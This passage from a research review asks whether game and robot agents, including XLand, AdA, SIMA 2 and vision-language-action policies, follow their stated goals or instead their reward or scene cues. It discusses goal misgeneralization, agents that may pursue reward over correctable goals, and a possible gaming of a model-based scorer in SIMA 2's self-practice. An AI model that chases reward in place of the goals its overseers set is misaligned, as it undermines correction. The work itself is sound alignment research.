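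Suppose a co-player is carrying the purple sphere to where the agent needs it. Tagging the co-player would then delay the agent's own goal, so such a game helps distinguish tagging out of habit from tagging to serve the goal. The paper doesn't report how often the agent tagged a helpful player or how much reward it lost. An agent that can't observe other players' goals might also reasonably tag them as a precaution. Ngo and colleagues' concern about behaviours that help with nearly every task applies here, because training on more goals wouldn't weaken the habit if removing rivals helped with most of them.

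The final agent showed a similar tendency in a rock-paper-scissors game. It could earn reward by holding any of three spheres, as long as the opponent wasn't holding the one that countered it. When the opponent held the yellow sphere, the agent could have earned reward by picking up the purple one, but it stole the yellow sphere and kept it from the opponent. This also satisfied the goal, though the goal didn't require confronting the opponent.

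In another test, the agent's goal was to put either the purple or the yellow sphere on an orange floor, while its opponent wanted the yellow sphere somewhere else. With more training, the agent chose the purple sphere more often, even though this didn't consistently earn it more reward. Stooke and colleagues interpret this as learning to avoid conflict. But the contested sphere was always yellow in the game they describe, and they used only one world, so a growing preference for purple spheres could produce the same pattern. Brown and Young's agents had such preferences between objects. Swapping the colours would have distinguished the two explanations.

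### What the network represents

Stooke and colleagues recorded about 180,000 moments from test tasks to find out what the agent's internal states contain. They arranged these states on a self-organising map, which places similar states close together, and checked whether a state's position on the map revealed facts about the game. They counted a fact as represented if they could recover it with at least 80% accuracy, averaged over cases where it was true and cases where it was false.

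By this standard, the network represented whether the agent was in a rewarding state, even though its policy never received the reward. It also represented whether the agent had correctly judged the conditions that made the state rewarding. It didn't represent the truth of every condition in the goal, which suggests that it mainly tracked the alternative the agent was pursuing. The part of the network that encodes the goal represented some details, such as how many alternatives the goal had, that were absent from the output that determines the agent's actions.

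These results are consistent with the agent recognising success by checking its goal. But they show only that the information was present in the network, and training had directly taught part of the network to predict which conditions were true. A stronger test would be to alter the representation of success mid-episode and see whether the agent then abandoned a solved puzzle or stopped at an unsolved one.

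### Swapping the goal without removing it

Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode while keeping the world fixed. They used 500 test tasks in which the goal was a single condition and the co-players stood still, and they extended each episode to one and a half times its usual length. After the first third, they gave the agent a different goal. From then on, it scored almost the same as an agent whose memory they had erased when the goal changed. In training, the agents' goal had never changed during an episode.

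Equal scores with and without memory don't prove that the agent read the new goal, because a goal-blind policy would ignore the change and might also score equally. The relevant measure is how far the scores exceed what an agent could get without the right goal. Stooke and colleagues compared them with random actions, but that baseline is too low because a competent agent wandering among the objects would score higher. A better baseline would have been the same episodes with the agent still given the old goal but scored on the new one. Stooke and colleagues credit the agent's flexibility partly to the network, which keeps its memory of the scene separate from the goal.

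Two of the hand-designed tasks come close to the room with the sphere and the cube. The agent starts with a yellow cube on its left and a black cube on its right, and loses sight of both once it chooses a path. The goal is the yellow cube in one task and the black cube in the other. The agent earned reward in both tasks, but it may have had time in the two minutes to go down one path and then the other. The paper reports only whether the agent ever earned reward, not which path it took first, which would have shown whether the goal determined its choice.

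Stooke and colleagues don't report testing an agent with its goal blanked or training one without a goal. The hide-and-seek results and the high scores on randomly matched tasks make it very likely that the goal input affects behaviour in many worlds, but how much of the score depends on it is unknown. Some of the co-players had trained on smaller goal spaces, such as goals with a single condition. However, the paper doesn't compare how well agents follow new goals after training on different numbers of goals, so its results can't show how many an agent needs before it learns to follow new ones.

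### New combinations of familiar conditions

The test goals were new combinations of conditions that also appeared in training. Each two-player game used up to six conditions. If 700,000 games drew them evenly from the 212 available, each condition would have appeared in up to about 20,000 games. A test goal such as "hold the purple sphere while near the black cube" may never have come up in training, but the agent would have had ample practice with both conditions.

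The vocabulary was also small. The worlds contained four shapes, but the goals named only three, leaving out the slab. No goal could refer to the past, an order of events or a number of objects. The network also received each condition already divided into a relation, colours and shapes, so it didn't have to learn how to break down a sentence. Stooke and colleagues held out whole games, but not a single pairing such as "yellow pyramid". Leaving a pairing out of every training goal and asking for it later could have tested whether the network had learned colours and shapes separately.

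Alignment researchers who discussed the work in 2021 disagreed about how general the agents were. One argued that a network becomes robust to changes in a feature roughly when that feature varies in training, and took XLand as support. The same researcher predicted that the agents would fail at goals outside their formulas, such as moving *all* the pyramids together, and in environments that looked very different from XLand. On this view, both positions on goal diversity are partly right, because diversity removes the correlations that designers vary and leaves the rest. Other readers saw the XLand agents as an early version of a general agent that would improve with scale. A sceptic replied that the physics never changed and that recognising a solved task is easier than planning how to solve it.

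*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explainer from August 2021, pointed out that the readable goals in DeepMind's demonstrations were unlike the randomly generated ones the agents trained on. A commenter added that thinking of the agent as receiving its goals in language would be misleading, because the input was too closely matched to the parts of the network that used it.

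Another commenter welcomed agents that take goals as inputs, but thought the agents used the goals only as information about how to get reward, so this training wouldn't produce agents that accept correction. XLand can't test this, because the simulator computes the reward directly from the goal formula. An agent that pursues the stated goal and one that pursues whatever it expects to be rewarded would behave the same in every episode. Telling them apart would require episodes in which the reward doesn't match the formula.

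Outside researchers couldn't easily run these missing tests because XLand wasn't publicly available. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) noted this in *XLand-MiniGrid* and released a simpler grid-world version. Their main experiments hid the goal from the agent, but the software also lets researchers provide it, and they did so in a preliminary experiment. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same software and also hides the goal, so its agents have to work out the task from the objects they see and the effects of their actions.

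## The Adaptive Agent: when the agent also observes its reward

The first XLand agents could recognise success only by comparing the scene with their goal. Their successor, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), also receives the reward it earned on the previous step. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind trained AdA to solve unfamiliar tasks by trial and error within minutes (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). Observing the reward helps AdA adapt, but it also gives the agent a second way, besides the stated goal, to find out what to do.

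### Hidden rules and repeated trials

AdA's world, XLand 2.0, adds production rules. A rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it disappear and the new ones appear. The program may show the agent a rule, hide it completely, or hide only an object or the relation in the condition.

In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent's goal is to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. Even an agent that reads its goal perfectly has to experiment, and a wrong guess can make the task impossible. The agent therefore gets several attempts, or trials, of 10 to 40 seconds each.

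The goals are simpler than in the original XLand. Each is a single relation (holding, touching, being near or seeing) or its negation, with no "and" or "or". With twelve kinds of object plus the agent, a single player can have at most 4 × 13 × 13 × 2 = 1,352 goals, some of which make no sense, compared with more than 10¹⁸ in the original XLand. XLand 2.0 allows at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, but nearly all of that variety comes from the rules rather than the goals.

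### Learning within an episode

AdA's training repeats the following steps:

1. The program picks a task and a number of trials, from one to six.
2. At every step, AdA receives an image, its goal, any visible rules, its previous action and its previous reward, and keeps a record of them in memory.
3. When a trial ends, the world returns to its starting state, apart from the direction the agent faces. The memory stays.
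4. After the last trial, the program clears the memory.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the agent earns more reward across all the trials.

Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn, because the agent learns at two speeds. It learns slowly through changes to its weights over billions of steps, and quickly within an episode through changes only to the contents of its memory. An agent that remembers which object earned nothing in the first trial can do better in the second, so training favours weights that make good use of such memories. After training, the weights stay fixed, so any improvement from one trial to the next comes from memory.

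In Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA spent the early trials trying different combinations of objects. Once it found the one that worked, it repeated that combination more efficiently. In the last of eight trials, it scored nearly as well as a copy given further training on the hand-designed test tasks.

AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. The largest gain came from the second trial, but AdA kept improving up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as it had in training. Bauer and colleagues also compared it on 30 hand-designed tasks with 100 people who had practised on 23 others. AdA's median score rose about as quickly over the trials as theirs did. The people reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores.

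People could solve one task, Spacer Tool, that AdA could not. The player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player must push them with a third object. Bauer and colleagues point out that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand. Neither further training on the hand-designed tasks nor a human demonstration helped. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this is a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

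### Two sources of information about what pays

In training, the simulator computes AdA's reward from the same goal it gives the agent, so the reward always matches the goal. Suppose a room contains a purple sphere and a yellow cube, the agent is given the goal of holding the sphere, and it has time to pick up one object in each of three trials. The table shows what three policies would do if the simulator rewarded holding the sphere, as in training, and if it rewarded holding the cube instead.

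| Policy | Sphere pays | Cube pays |
|---|---|---|
| Always fetches what the goal names | Sphere, sphere, sphere | Sphere, sphere, sphere |
| Starts with what the goal names, switches if it doesn't pay | Sphere, sphere, sphere | Sphere, cube, cube |
| Ignores the goal, starts with the cube, switches if it doesn't pay | Cube, sphere, sphere | Cube, cube, cube |

The first two policies behave identically as long as the goal and the reward agree. The third differs from them only in the first trial.

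This affects how to read AdA's results, because Bauer and colleagues report the score in the last trial. A policy that ignores its goal and tries a new object in each trial until one gives reward will also get a higher last-trial score when it has more trials. Improvement over trials is therefore not evidence that an agent uses its goal. A high score in the first trial is better evidence, although AdA can still try several things within that trial and observe which one gives reward.

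Stopping at the right time is also weaker evidence that an agent reads its goal in AdA's case than it was for the earlier agents, because AdA observes its reward. One earlier agent left three cubes alone once they were in the right arrangement, even though it couldn't observe its reward. Some of AdA's tasks begin with the goal already met, and the agent only has to avoid spoiling it. AdA could succeed at these without reading its goal, by leaving things alone for as long as reward arrives.

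Training probably favours the second policy in the table over the first. If the agent misreads its goal in one task out of ten and keeps misreading it for the whole episode, the first policy succeeds in an average of 2.7 out of three trials and the second in 2.9, because the second can recover after one failure. The goal input is always correct in training, but the agent may misread it, while the reward shows directly whether the goal has been met.

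### A test that would separate them

To test whether AdA follows its goal or its reward, an experimenter could give it the goal of holding the sphere but reward it for holding the cube. The room should have no hidden rules, since those might explain why holding the sphere brought no reward. An agent that never touches the cube can't learn that holding it is rewarded, so the experimenter could start the second trial with the cube already in the agent's hand and the reward arriving. Keeping the cube would suggest that the agent follows the reward, while putting it down and fetching the sphere would suggest that it follows the goal. A control in which nothing is rewarded would show whether the agent abandons the sphere even without a more rewarding alternative.

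An agent that kept the cube might be pursuing reward for its own sake, or it might have learned to treat missing reward as a sign that it had misread its goal, an inference that would usually have been correct in training. To make the second explanation less likely, the experimenter could first run several trials in which the sphere gives reward, then switch the reward to the cube. By then the agent would have good evidence that it had read the goal correctly.

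Neither Bauer and colleagues nor later researchers studying similar agents appear to have run this test. Bauer and colleagues varied the agent's memory, its size, its training tasks and the method for selecting them, but the reward always matched the stated goal. A few results are still relevant to the question.

Two of the hand-designed tasks give AdA much the same choice between two paths that the earlier agents faced, with the black cube on the left and the yellow cube on the right. AdA did worse when the goal named the yellow cube, and without help it tended to go to the black one. Bauer and colleagues suggest it had learned to prefer either black cubes or going left. So even in a simple scene, the stated goal didn't reliably override a habit from training.

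The difference appeared when AdA had few trials, which suggests that experience from earlier trials helped correct the mistake. A demonstration in the first trial also corrected it, and AdA went to the yellow cube in the second. Neither correction shows that AdA had started to follow its goal, because it could have avoided a path that had earned no reward or repeated one that had.

AdA also receives the number of trials remaining, as it did throughout training. An agent with eight trials loses less by exploring in the first one than an agent with only one trial, but AdA's first-trial scores were almost exactly the same in both cases. Bauer and colleagues say this may be the best policy for these tasks or may reflect a limitation of the training.

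Observed reward doesn't always override other inputs either. Shah and colleagues' agent kept following a misleading bot to the coloured spheres even though it observed negative reward. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the original paper on that agent, reports that it even repeated a wrong path after the demonstrator had left. In both cases, the reward conflicted with a demonstrator that had always been right in training. AdA's goal input had always been right too, so AdA could likewise have learned to rely on it, despite the advantage of switching when a goal doesn't seem to bring reward. The proposed remedy for the misled agent was to train it with a wider range of bots. The equivalent for AdA would be to include training episodes where the goal and the reward conflict, but the designers would first have to decide which of the two the agent should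 follow.

### From 200 million tasks to 25 billion

Bauer and colleagues tested the effect of task variety by training agents on two pools of tasks. Each task combines a world with a game, which consists of a goal and its production rules.

| | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Tasks | 200 million | 25 billion |
| Uses of each world per million tasks played | 250 | 20 |
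| Uses of each game per million tasks played | 20 | 2 |

They trained a smaller and a larger agent on each pool, with 23 million and 75 million parameters in the part of the network that handles memory. All four agents trained for 25 billion steps with the same task-selection method, and all began by imitating the same teacher, an agent trained on the small pool.

On held-out tasks, agents of both sizes scored higher after training on the large pool. The gain was especially clear at the 20th percentile, the score an agent exceeds on 80% of tasks. The larger agent gained more than the smaller one. Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign that large models are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the research leading up to AdA, restates this as an established finding.

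Running out of tasks can't have caused the overfitting. Each selected task ran for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps each, so an agent could train on at most about 11 million tasks in 25 billion steps. If the number and length of trials were average, the figure would be closer to one million. But agents trained on the small pool saw the same worlds and games about ten times as often (last two rows of the table), and a larger network has more capacity to memorize them. This makes the explanation plausible, but comparing each agent's scores on training and held-out tasks would test it more directly. Bauer and colleagues trained only one agent per condition, though five runs of the smaller agent in another experiment gave similar scores.

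The experiment shows that training on more varied tasks makes an agent more competent in new ones, but it doesn't show the effect of more varied goals, because the small pool already contained almost every possible goal. The program drew goals at random from at most 1,352 possibilities, so each appeared in about 37 or more of the small pool's 50,000 games on average. The held-out tasks combined familiar goals with new rules and worlds. The reward also agreed with the goal in all of these tasks, so a higher score could reflect better use of the goal, better use of the reward, or better navigation.

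In another experiment, Bauer and colleagues kept the same kinds of goals and rules but changed the variety of worlds. They trained some agents in 4,000 different worlds and others in one empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. In the empty room, performance began to fall once the memory part of the network exceeded 42 million parameters, while in the varied worlds it kept improving up to at least 75 million. The two groups had different teachers, which could account for some of the difference, but the result fits the view that varied worlds mainly build competence.

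### Later agents that learn from reward

Nikulin and colleagues tested new goals more directly in their grid-world version of XLand. In their main experiments, agents had to work out a hidden goal from the reward. The researchers removed some types of goal from training, then tested agents on 4,096 tasks with those types. The agents did much worse on these than on the training tasks, even in the benchmark with the least varied tasks. In the preliminary experiment, agents received their goals and rules. Training on 65,536 tasks was enough for them to solve simple new tasks, but their 20th-percentile score on 1,024 new tasks was close to zero. Other researchers could use this software to run the conflict test by showing an agent one goal and rewarding another.

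Other successors also have to infer hidden features of their task. The agent in *METTA* (2026) uses its memory to infer a target speed from interaction, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) varies the hidden mechanisms of multiplayer games.

Researchers have since applied meta-reinforcement learning to language models, which can keep earlier attempts in their prompt instead of a separate memory. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues trained models on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, with three attempts at each task. A model with 14 billion parameters then matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, neither of which it had trained on. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), Jiang, Jiang and colleagues had a smaller model write a reflection after each failed attempt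 and trained it on how well the next attempt went. Its success rates on three tasks were 11 to 19 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. *MAGE* (2026) extends a similar method to games against opponents. Lin and colleagues' reward counts completed tasks, so it never conflicts with the task.

Even without such training, a language model can observe both its goal and its reward. The method in *Reward Is Enough* (2025) gives the model a prompt containing a task description, its earlier attempts and a numerical reward for each attempt. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such rewards matter, using six models and four benchmarks. Flipping, randomizing or removing the rewards barely changed how much the models improved, even when the prompt told them to reason about the rewards. Shuffled or corrupted records of earlier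 attempts also helped as much as real ones.

These models therefore made little use of the reward, but the stated task didn't necessarily determine what they did, since even corrupted attempts improved their results. Models trained like those of Lin and colleagues may respond more strongly to reward, because their training favours learning from earlier attempts. Flipping the rewards in their prompts would test this.

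## SIMA and SIMA 2: testing whether game agents use their instructions

The XLand agents and AdA received their goals in a formal code and learned from reward. SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent) receives its goals as English sentences and learned by imitating people playing video games. It never observes a reward, so it can work out what to do only from the instruction and the scene. Google DeepMind's *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA and tested whether it needed the instruction.

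### Learning from people's play

SIMA receives the same screen image as a human player and outputs key presses and mouse movements. DeepMind recorded people in more than ten 3D environments, including commercial games such as No Man's Sky (space exploration) and Valheim (Viking survival), and research environments such as a simulated house full of objects. Typical instructions were "go to your ship" and "cut the potato", and most took less than about ten seconds to carry out.

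People supplied the instructions in two ways. In some sessions, one person told another what to do while both watched the same screen. In others, a single player played freely, and someone later wrote instructions to fit the recording. The second method can make instructions correlate with scenes. A player who comes across a raspberry bush will often pick the raspberries, so the label "get raspberries" will tend to appear with scenes where that is the obvious thing to do. XLand's generator, by contrast, matched goals and worlds at random.

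### Scenes that give the task away

Abi Raad and colleagues warn that an agent can sometimes infer the task from the scene alone. If a kitchen contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent may cut the carrot without using the instruction. *InstructMove* (2026) gives the same warning about robots, which may pick up an obvious target even when the instruction names something absent or is empty. A test scene therefore has to allow several actions, and ideally the experimenter gives several instructions from the same starting state.

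DeepMind designed some of its tests to check whether the agent uses its instructions. Many tasks in the research environments include distractor objects, and the agent fails as soon as it interacts with one, so it can't succeed by trying objects in turn until one works. In other tasks, a new instruction interrupts the first, and the agent has to switch to it.

Commercial games have no built-in way to detect when a player has carried out an arbitrary instruction, so DeepMind used software that detects on-screen messages, or asked people with at least 16 hours' experience of the game to judge videos. It told the judges to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

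The full set had 1,485 tasks in seven environments. Abi Raad and colleagues report success by environment and by type of skill, so their results don't show how often SIMA touched a distractor or kept following an old instruction.

### An agent trained without language

Abi Raad and colleagues also trained an agent that never received instructions in training or testing. It did far worse than SIMA in every environment. On a separate set of No Man's Sky tasks, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time and the agent without language 11%. Experienced human players succeeded only 60% of the time, partly because the judging was strict. For example, one player who was told to recharge a mining beam failed because they opened the starship menu first.

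DeepMind trained SIMA with three random seeds but each comparison agent with only one. The agent without language might have scored somewhat differently on another run, but the gap appeared in all seven environments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But a better goal-blind policy might have scored more than 11%. An imitator without instructions learns the mixture of everything players did in a scene. If players in one place mined carbon 80% of the time and salt 20%, and the test requests follow the same shares, an agent that copies this mixture succeeds 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while one that always mines carbon succeeds 80% of the time. The strict judging also counts against an agent that wanders before it happens to do the right thing. These effects probably don't account for the whole gap, but they make 11% a low estimate of what an agent could achieve from the scene alone.

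Another comparison suggests that SIMA's use of language carries over between games. DeepMind trained separate agents with language on all the environments but one, then tested each in the environment left out of its training. These agents almost always beat the agent without language. They could, for example, grab an object identified by its colour in a game they had not been trained to play. In some cases, the parts of the network that process images had already been trained on the missing game. That was not the case for Goat Simulator 3, where the agent still did about as well as one trained only on that game.

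SIMA also outperformed agents trained on a single environment, by an average of 67%. That could be because it had more goals, more worlds or more data. DeepMind didn't train single-environment agents without language, so the comparison can't show whether broader training made SIMA rely more on its instructions.

### What a wrong instruction would add

The agent without language is a different network from SIMA. Its low scores show that the tasks require an instruction, and SIMA's higher scores show that instructions affect what SIMA does. Neither result shows what SIMA does when the scene suggests a different task from the one in the instruction.

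Suppose two agents each succeed at 34 of 100 tasks. The first gets stuck on the other 66. The second gets stuck on 16 and, in the remaining 50, competently does whatever players usually did in that scene. Both have the same success rate and the same advantage over an agent without language, but only the second has a serious problem with goal misgeneralization.

An experimenter could tell them apart by putting the trained agent in the kitchen with the knife, the board and the carrot, asking it to put the carrot in the fridge, and recording whether it does that, cuts the carrot or does neither. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a similar test on robot policies, one of which ignored the new instruction when the scene's layout predicted the task. SIMA's interruption tests come closest to this because they change the trained agent's instruction. But a high score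 in those tests would show only that SIMA can drop a task it has started, unless the new instruction also conflicted with the task the scene suggested.

### Amplifying the instruction

DeepMind didn't run SIMA exactly as training left it. At each step, the network calculates a score for every possible action, and actions with higher scores are more likely. DeepMind calculated these scores twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerated the difference:

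π_CFG = π(image, language) + λ(π(image, language) − π(image, ·)).

Here π stands for the scores, the dot for a missing instruction, and λ for the strength of the exaggeration. This method, called classifier-free guidance, was first used to make image generators follow text descriptions more closely.

Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B. The scene favours A, but the instruction asks for B.

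| | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| With the instruction | 1.6 | 1.4 | 45% |
| With guidance, λ = 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 65% |

The instruction lowers A's score by 0.4 and raises B's by the same amount, but B still scores slightly lower than A. At λ = 1, guidance adds the same changes again, and B scores higher. In this example, any λ above 0.25 would be enough.

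Guidance multiplies an action's usual probability by (p(a | o, g) / p(a | o))^λ, which favours actions that are much more common with the instruction than without it. A high λ can therefore make the agent too unlikely to take an ordinary action the task also needs, such as walking forward, that players do just as often without the instruction.

Abi Raad and colleagues compared SIMA with and without guidance in three research environments. SIMA did noticeably worse without it but still significantly better than the agent trained without language. They show the size of the effect only in a chart.

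So training on a wide range of instructions was enough to make SIMA use them, but emphasizing the instruction more strongly still helped. One interpretation is that SIMA had learned what the instructions meant but gave them too little weight relative to the scene, as in the table. If so, the goal input would be decisive in the weakest sense but often not in the second, which requires it to override what the scene suggests.

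The recordings could also be responsible. If players whose recordings were labelled B actually did A 55% of the time, because they were slow to start or the label fitted loosely, a perfect imitator would do the same. Guidance can also help by making an agent less random. Researchers could check this by making the agent choose its highest-scoring action more often without changing the weight of the instruction. In the table, that would make A even more likely, so if it helped SIMA as much as guidance did, the weight given to language probably wasn't the problem.

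Another game agent provides some evidence that training itself can leave instructions with too little weight. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that ByteDance trained on more than 20,000 hours of recorded play. Over 90% of the recorded actions repeated the previous one, so a network could predict most of them without using the instructions. The developers found that the trained agent might ignore its instructions and press the keys most common in training, such as W. It might also press the space bar to jump when the prompt assigned jumping to the up arrow.

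To remedy this, they randomly changed the keys in the recordings and described the new ones in the prompt. In one recording, X might replace W as the key for moving forward. The agent then had to use the prompt to choose the right key. More hours of play in which W always meant forward wouldn't have required this, and the same principle applies to instructions about goals.

Guidance can only amplify an effect that training has already produced. If an agent's scores are the same with and without the instruction, there is no difference to amplify. If the agent has learned that "purple sphere" means "go left", guidance will make it go left more reliably. *RoboFollow* (2026) found that guidance and several other remedies were not enough for robust instruction following in robots.

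### SIMA 2 and its training

SIMA had to learn language from the labels on its recordings, so its vocabulary was largely limited to the words in them. Its successor, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a smaller version of Google's Gemini model that could already interpret text and images. SIMA 2 writes its key presses and mouse movements as text, and can also reason in words and talk to the user.

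Most of SIMA 2's training data again came from people playing games. A smaller set added reasoning and dialogue that a larger Gemini model had written to fit the recordings. SIMA 2 then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks, each with a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked for success. Some tasks gave extra rewards meant to improve instruction following.

The source of these tasks affects how much SIMA 2 needed its instructions. DeepMind put people in random game states and asked them to suggest several tasks a player could do from there. If training used several suggestions from one state, the scene alone couldn't identify the task. DeepMind then added more tasks by finding things players achieved in the recordings and pairing each with a game state from shortly before. These tasks are more likely to be guessable from the scene, because a player went on to do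 them.

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA in the games both had trained on, and came close to human performance. It also beat SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in each of two environments that neither had trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once at 26, and SIMA at only two. The tasks were hard, since people new to these games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA on their first attempts. With a person giving it instructions, SIMA 2 also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game with unfamiliar tools.

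### Does SIMA 2 need its instructions?

The SIMA Team report no version of SIMA 2 trained without language, no test with the instruction removed, and no test that swaps instructions in a fixed scene. They don't mention guidance either. It is therefore unclear how much of SIMA 2's higher success comes from following instructions better and how much from playing better.

The SIMA 2 paper did test Gemini models without game training. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro model on 7.0%. These models received the instructions and presumably understood most of them, but they couldn't control the games. The result shows that SIMA 2 needed training in how to act, but not whether it needs to be told what to do.

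Some of the new tests make it harder to succeed without reading the instructions. In one type, the agent must complete a series of instructions, each given after it completes the last. An agent that ignored them would have to do the right tasks in the right order by luck. In another type, the agent fails if it takes too many actions after finishing the task. But the SIMA Team don't report separate results for either type, and because each new instruction in a series arrives after the previous task is finished, the series don't test whether an instruction can override an unfinished task.

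The demonstrations provide better evidence that SIMA 2 responds to what instructions mean. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it inferred that this meant a red house and went to the correct one. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game training was in English. An agent that had only linked particular English phrases to particular movements couldn't have done this. Gemini's earlier training on text and images probably explains much of this ability, so the variety of goals in the games may have contributed little.

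Other demonstrations are less convincing because the agent may have inferred the task from the scene. SIMA 2 chopped down a tree when its instruction was an axe emoji and a tree emoji, but players of survival games commonly do this anyway when they have an axe and see a tree. A better test would be to ask for something less usual in the same scene, such as walking around the tree.

In one demonstration, a user told a system combining Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 to do the opposite of every later instruction. The system went left when told to go right, and stayed on the ground when told to jump. Gemini Pro worked out what to do and passed its own instructions to SIMA 2, so SIMA 2 may have received an instruction to go left. The demonstration shows that the combined system could follow an unusual request, but it provides little evidence about whether SIMA 2 follows instructions when the scene suggests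 a different action.

### Tasks that Gemini sets

SIMA 2 can also practise without people. One Gemini model proposes a task based on the current state of the game, and SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model then scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts.

DeepMind first tried the scoring and training on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA. SIMA 2 initially scored at least 50 on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it did so on all of them, and its average score beat that of experienced players. The same model scored both the training and these results, so SIMA 2 may have partly learned to do things that this model overrates. After training with the full method, people guided the improved agent through the game, which gave a more independent check. The agent built a shelter within an hour, which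 the original SIMA 2 hadn't managed.

DeepMind asked Gemini to propose tasks that SIMA 2 could probably achieve from the current state. This method could produce almost unlimited goals, but it may also bring back the problem of the carrot. If berries are in view, Gemini may well propose gathering them, and SIMA 2 can improve by learning to do the obvious thing. One practice task, in a world generated by DeepMind's Genie 3 model, was to find a lollipop in a candy store. Practice in such city scenes also improved SIMA 2's scores on most test tasks in natural landscapes. Whether it also learned to rely more on the instruction would depend on how often different tasks started from the same state, which the SIMA Team don't report.

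### Later tests on game agents

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) took an agent trained with instructions and tested it without one. Its training data was more than 8,300 hours of human play, which a commercial AI model labelled afterwards. The test was a maze in the shooting game Quake, where a player must press three red buttons to open a door. From the same starting point, the agent succeeded substantially more often when told to "press the red button" than with no instruction.

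The missing instruction is unlikely to have confused the agent, because many of the training frames had none. With only five runs per condition, even a rise from one success to four could easily be chance, but the instruction helped at all four model sizes. The maze also required the instructed action anyway. Telling the agent to leave the buttons alone, or to go somewhere else, would have tested whether an instruction could override its usual way of playing. Yue and colleagues note that their agent follows only simple instructions similar to those in its training.

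Yue and colleagues also measured whether their models relied on what was on the screen or just continued their own previous actions. They replaced some of the images with images from other scenes in the same game and calculated how much the predicted actions changed. Models trained on more data generally responded more to the images, which supports the view that larger and more varied datasets can weaken a shortcut like continuing previous actions. Swapping the instructions in the same way would show whether more data also makes an agent rely more on language, but they don't report that test.

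In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed training games that require the agent to use its instructions. An AI coding agent wrote 41 Roblox games, along with scripted players to demonstrate them. The tasks came in pairs with identical scenes but different goals, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. The researchers used a game only if a scripted player pursuing the wrong goal rarely passed.

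If both tasks in a pair are equally common, an agent that ignores the instruction succeeds at most half the time. The resulting agent, Script2Play, learned from 150 hours of scripted play in these games and Minecraft. It succeeded on 69.6% of tasks in a Minecraft benchmark, compared with 64.5% for a version of Game-TARS trained on about 22,000 hours.

Script2Play's results can't be credited to the paired games alone, since it also started from a different model and had demonstrations made for particular skills. The checks tested the games rather than the finished agent. Liu and colleagues don't report how Script2Play performs without an instruction, or whether it switches from red to blue when only the instruction changes. Their paired scenes would make that second test easy to run.

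One experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how training on more kinds of task can teach agents a habit that hurts their performance in a new game. Agents trained only on games about dodging and survival scored 0.74 in a survival game they hadn't seen. When the researchers added games about running and jumping, the score dropped to 0.43, because the agents kept moving forward and fell sooner. Adding combat games instead didn't lower the score, even though it reduced the share of survival games in training by just as much.

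## Robot policies: removing the instruction, changing it and moving the object

With a robot at a table, an experimenter can leave the scene unchanged, give a different instruction and see where the hand goes. Nobody ran this test on SIMA 2, but several groups ran such tests on robots in 2025 and 2026, mostly on vision-language-action models. These are robot policies built on a network that can already interpret images and text. They turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Like SIMA, they learn by imitation and never observe a reward. Developers usually train them on a large mixture of robot recordings, then fine-tune them on a few dozen demonstrations of each target task.

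Most of the tests use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. It has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, while in the other suites the scene almost always identifies the task. *RoboFollow* calculates that a LIBERO scene leaves an average of 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the task, of which the Goal suite accounts for 0.83.

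### Removing the instruction

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 without instructions. All three models had been fine-tuned on LIBERO with instructions. Lian and colleagues instead trained a model that never received an instruction. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction withheld | π0, instruction withheld | π0.5, instruction withheld | Lian and colleagues' model, trained without instructions |
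|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83.2 | 28.0 | 68.2 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.2 | 26.8 | 56.6 | 99.6 |
| Long | 85.0 | 15.6 | 71.6 | 86.0 |
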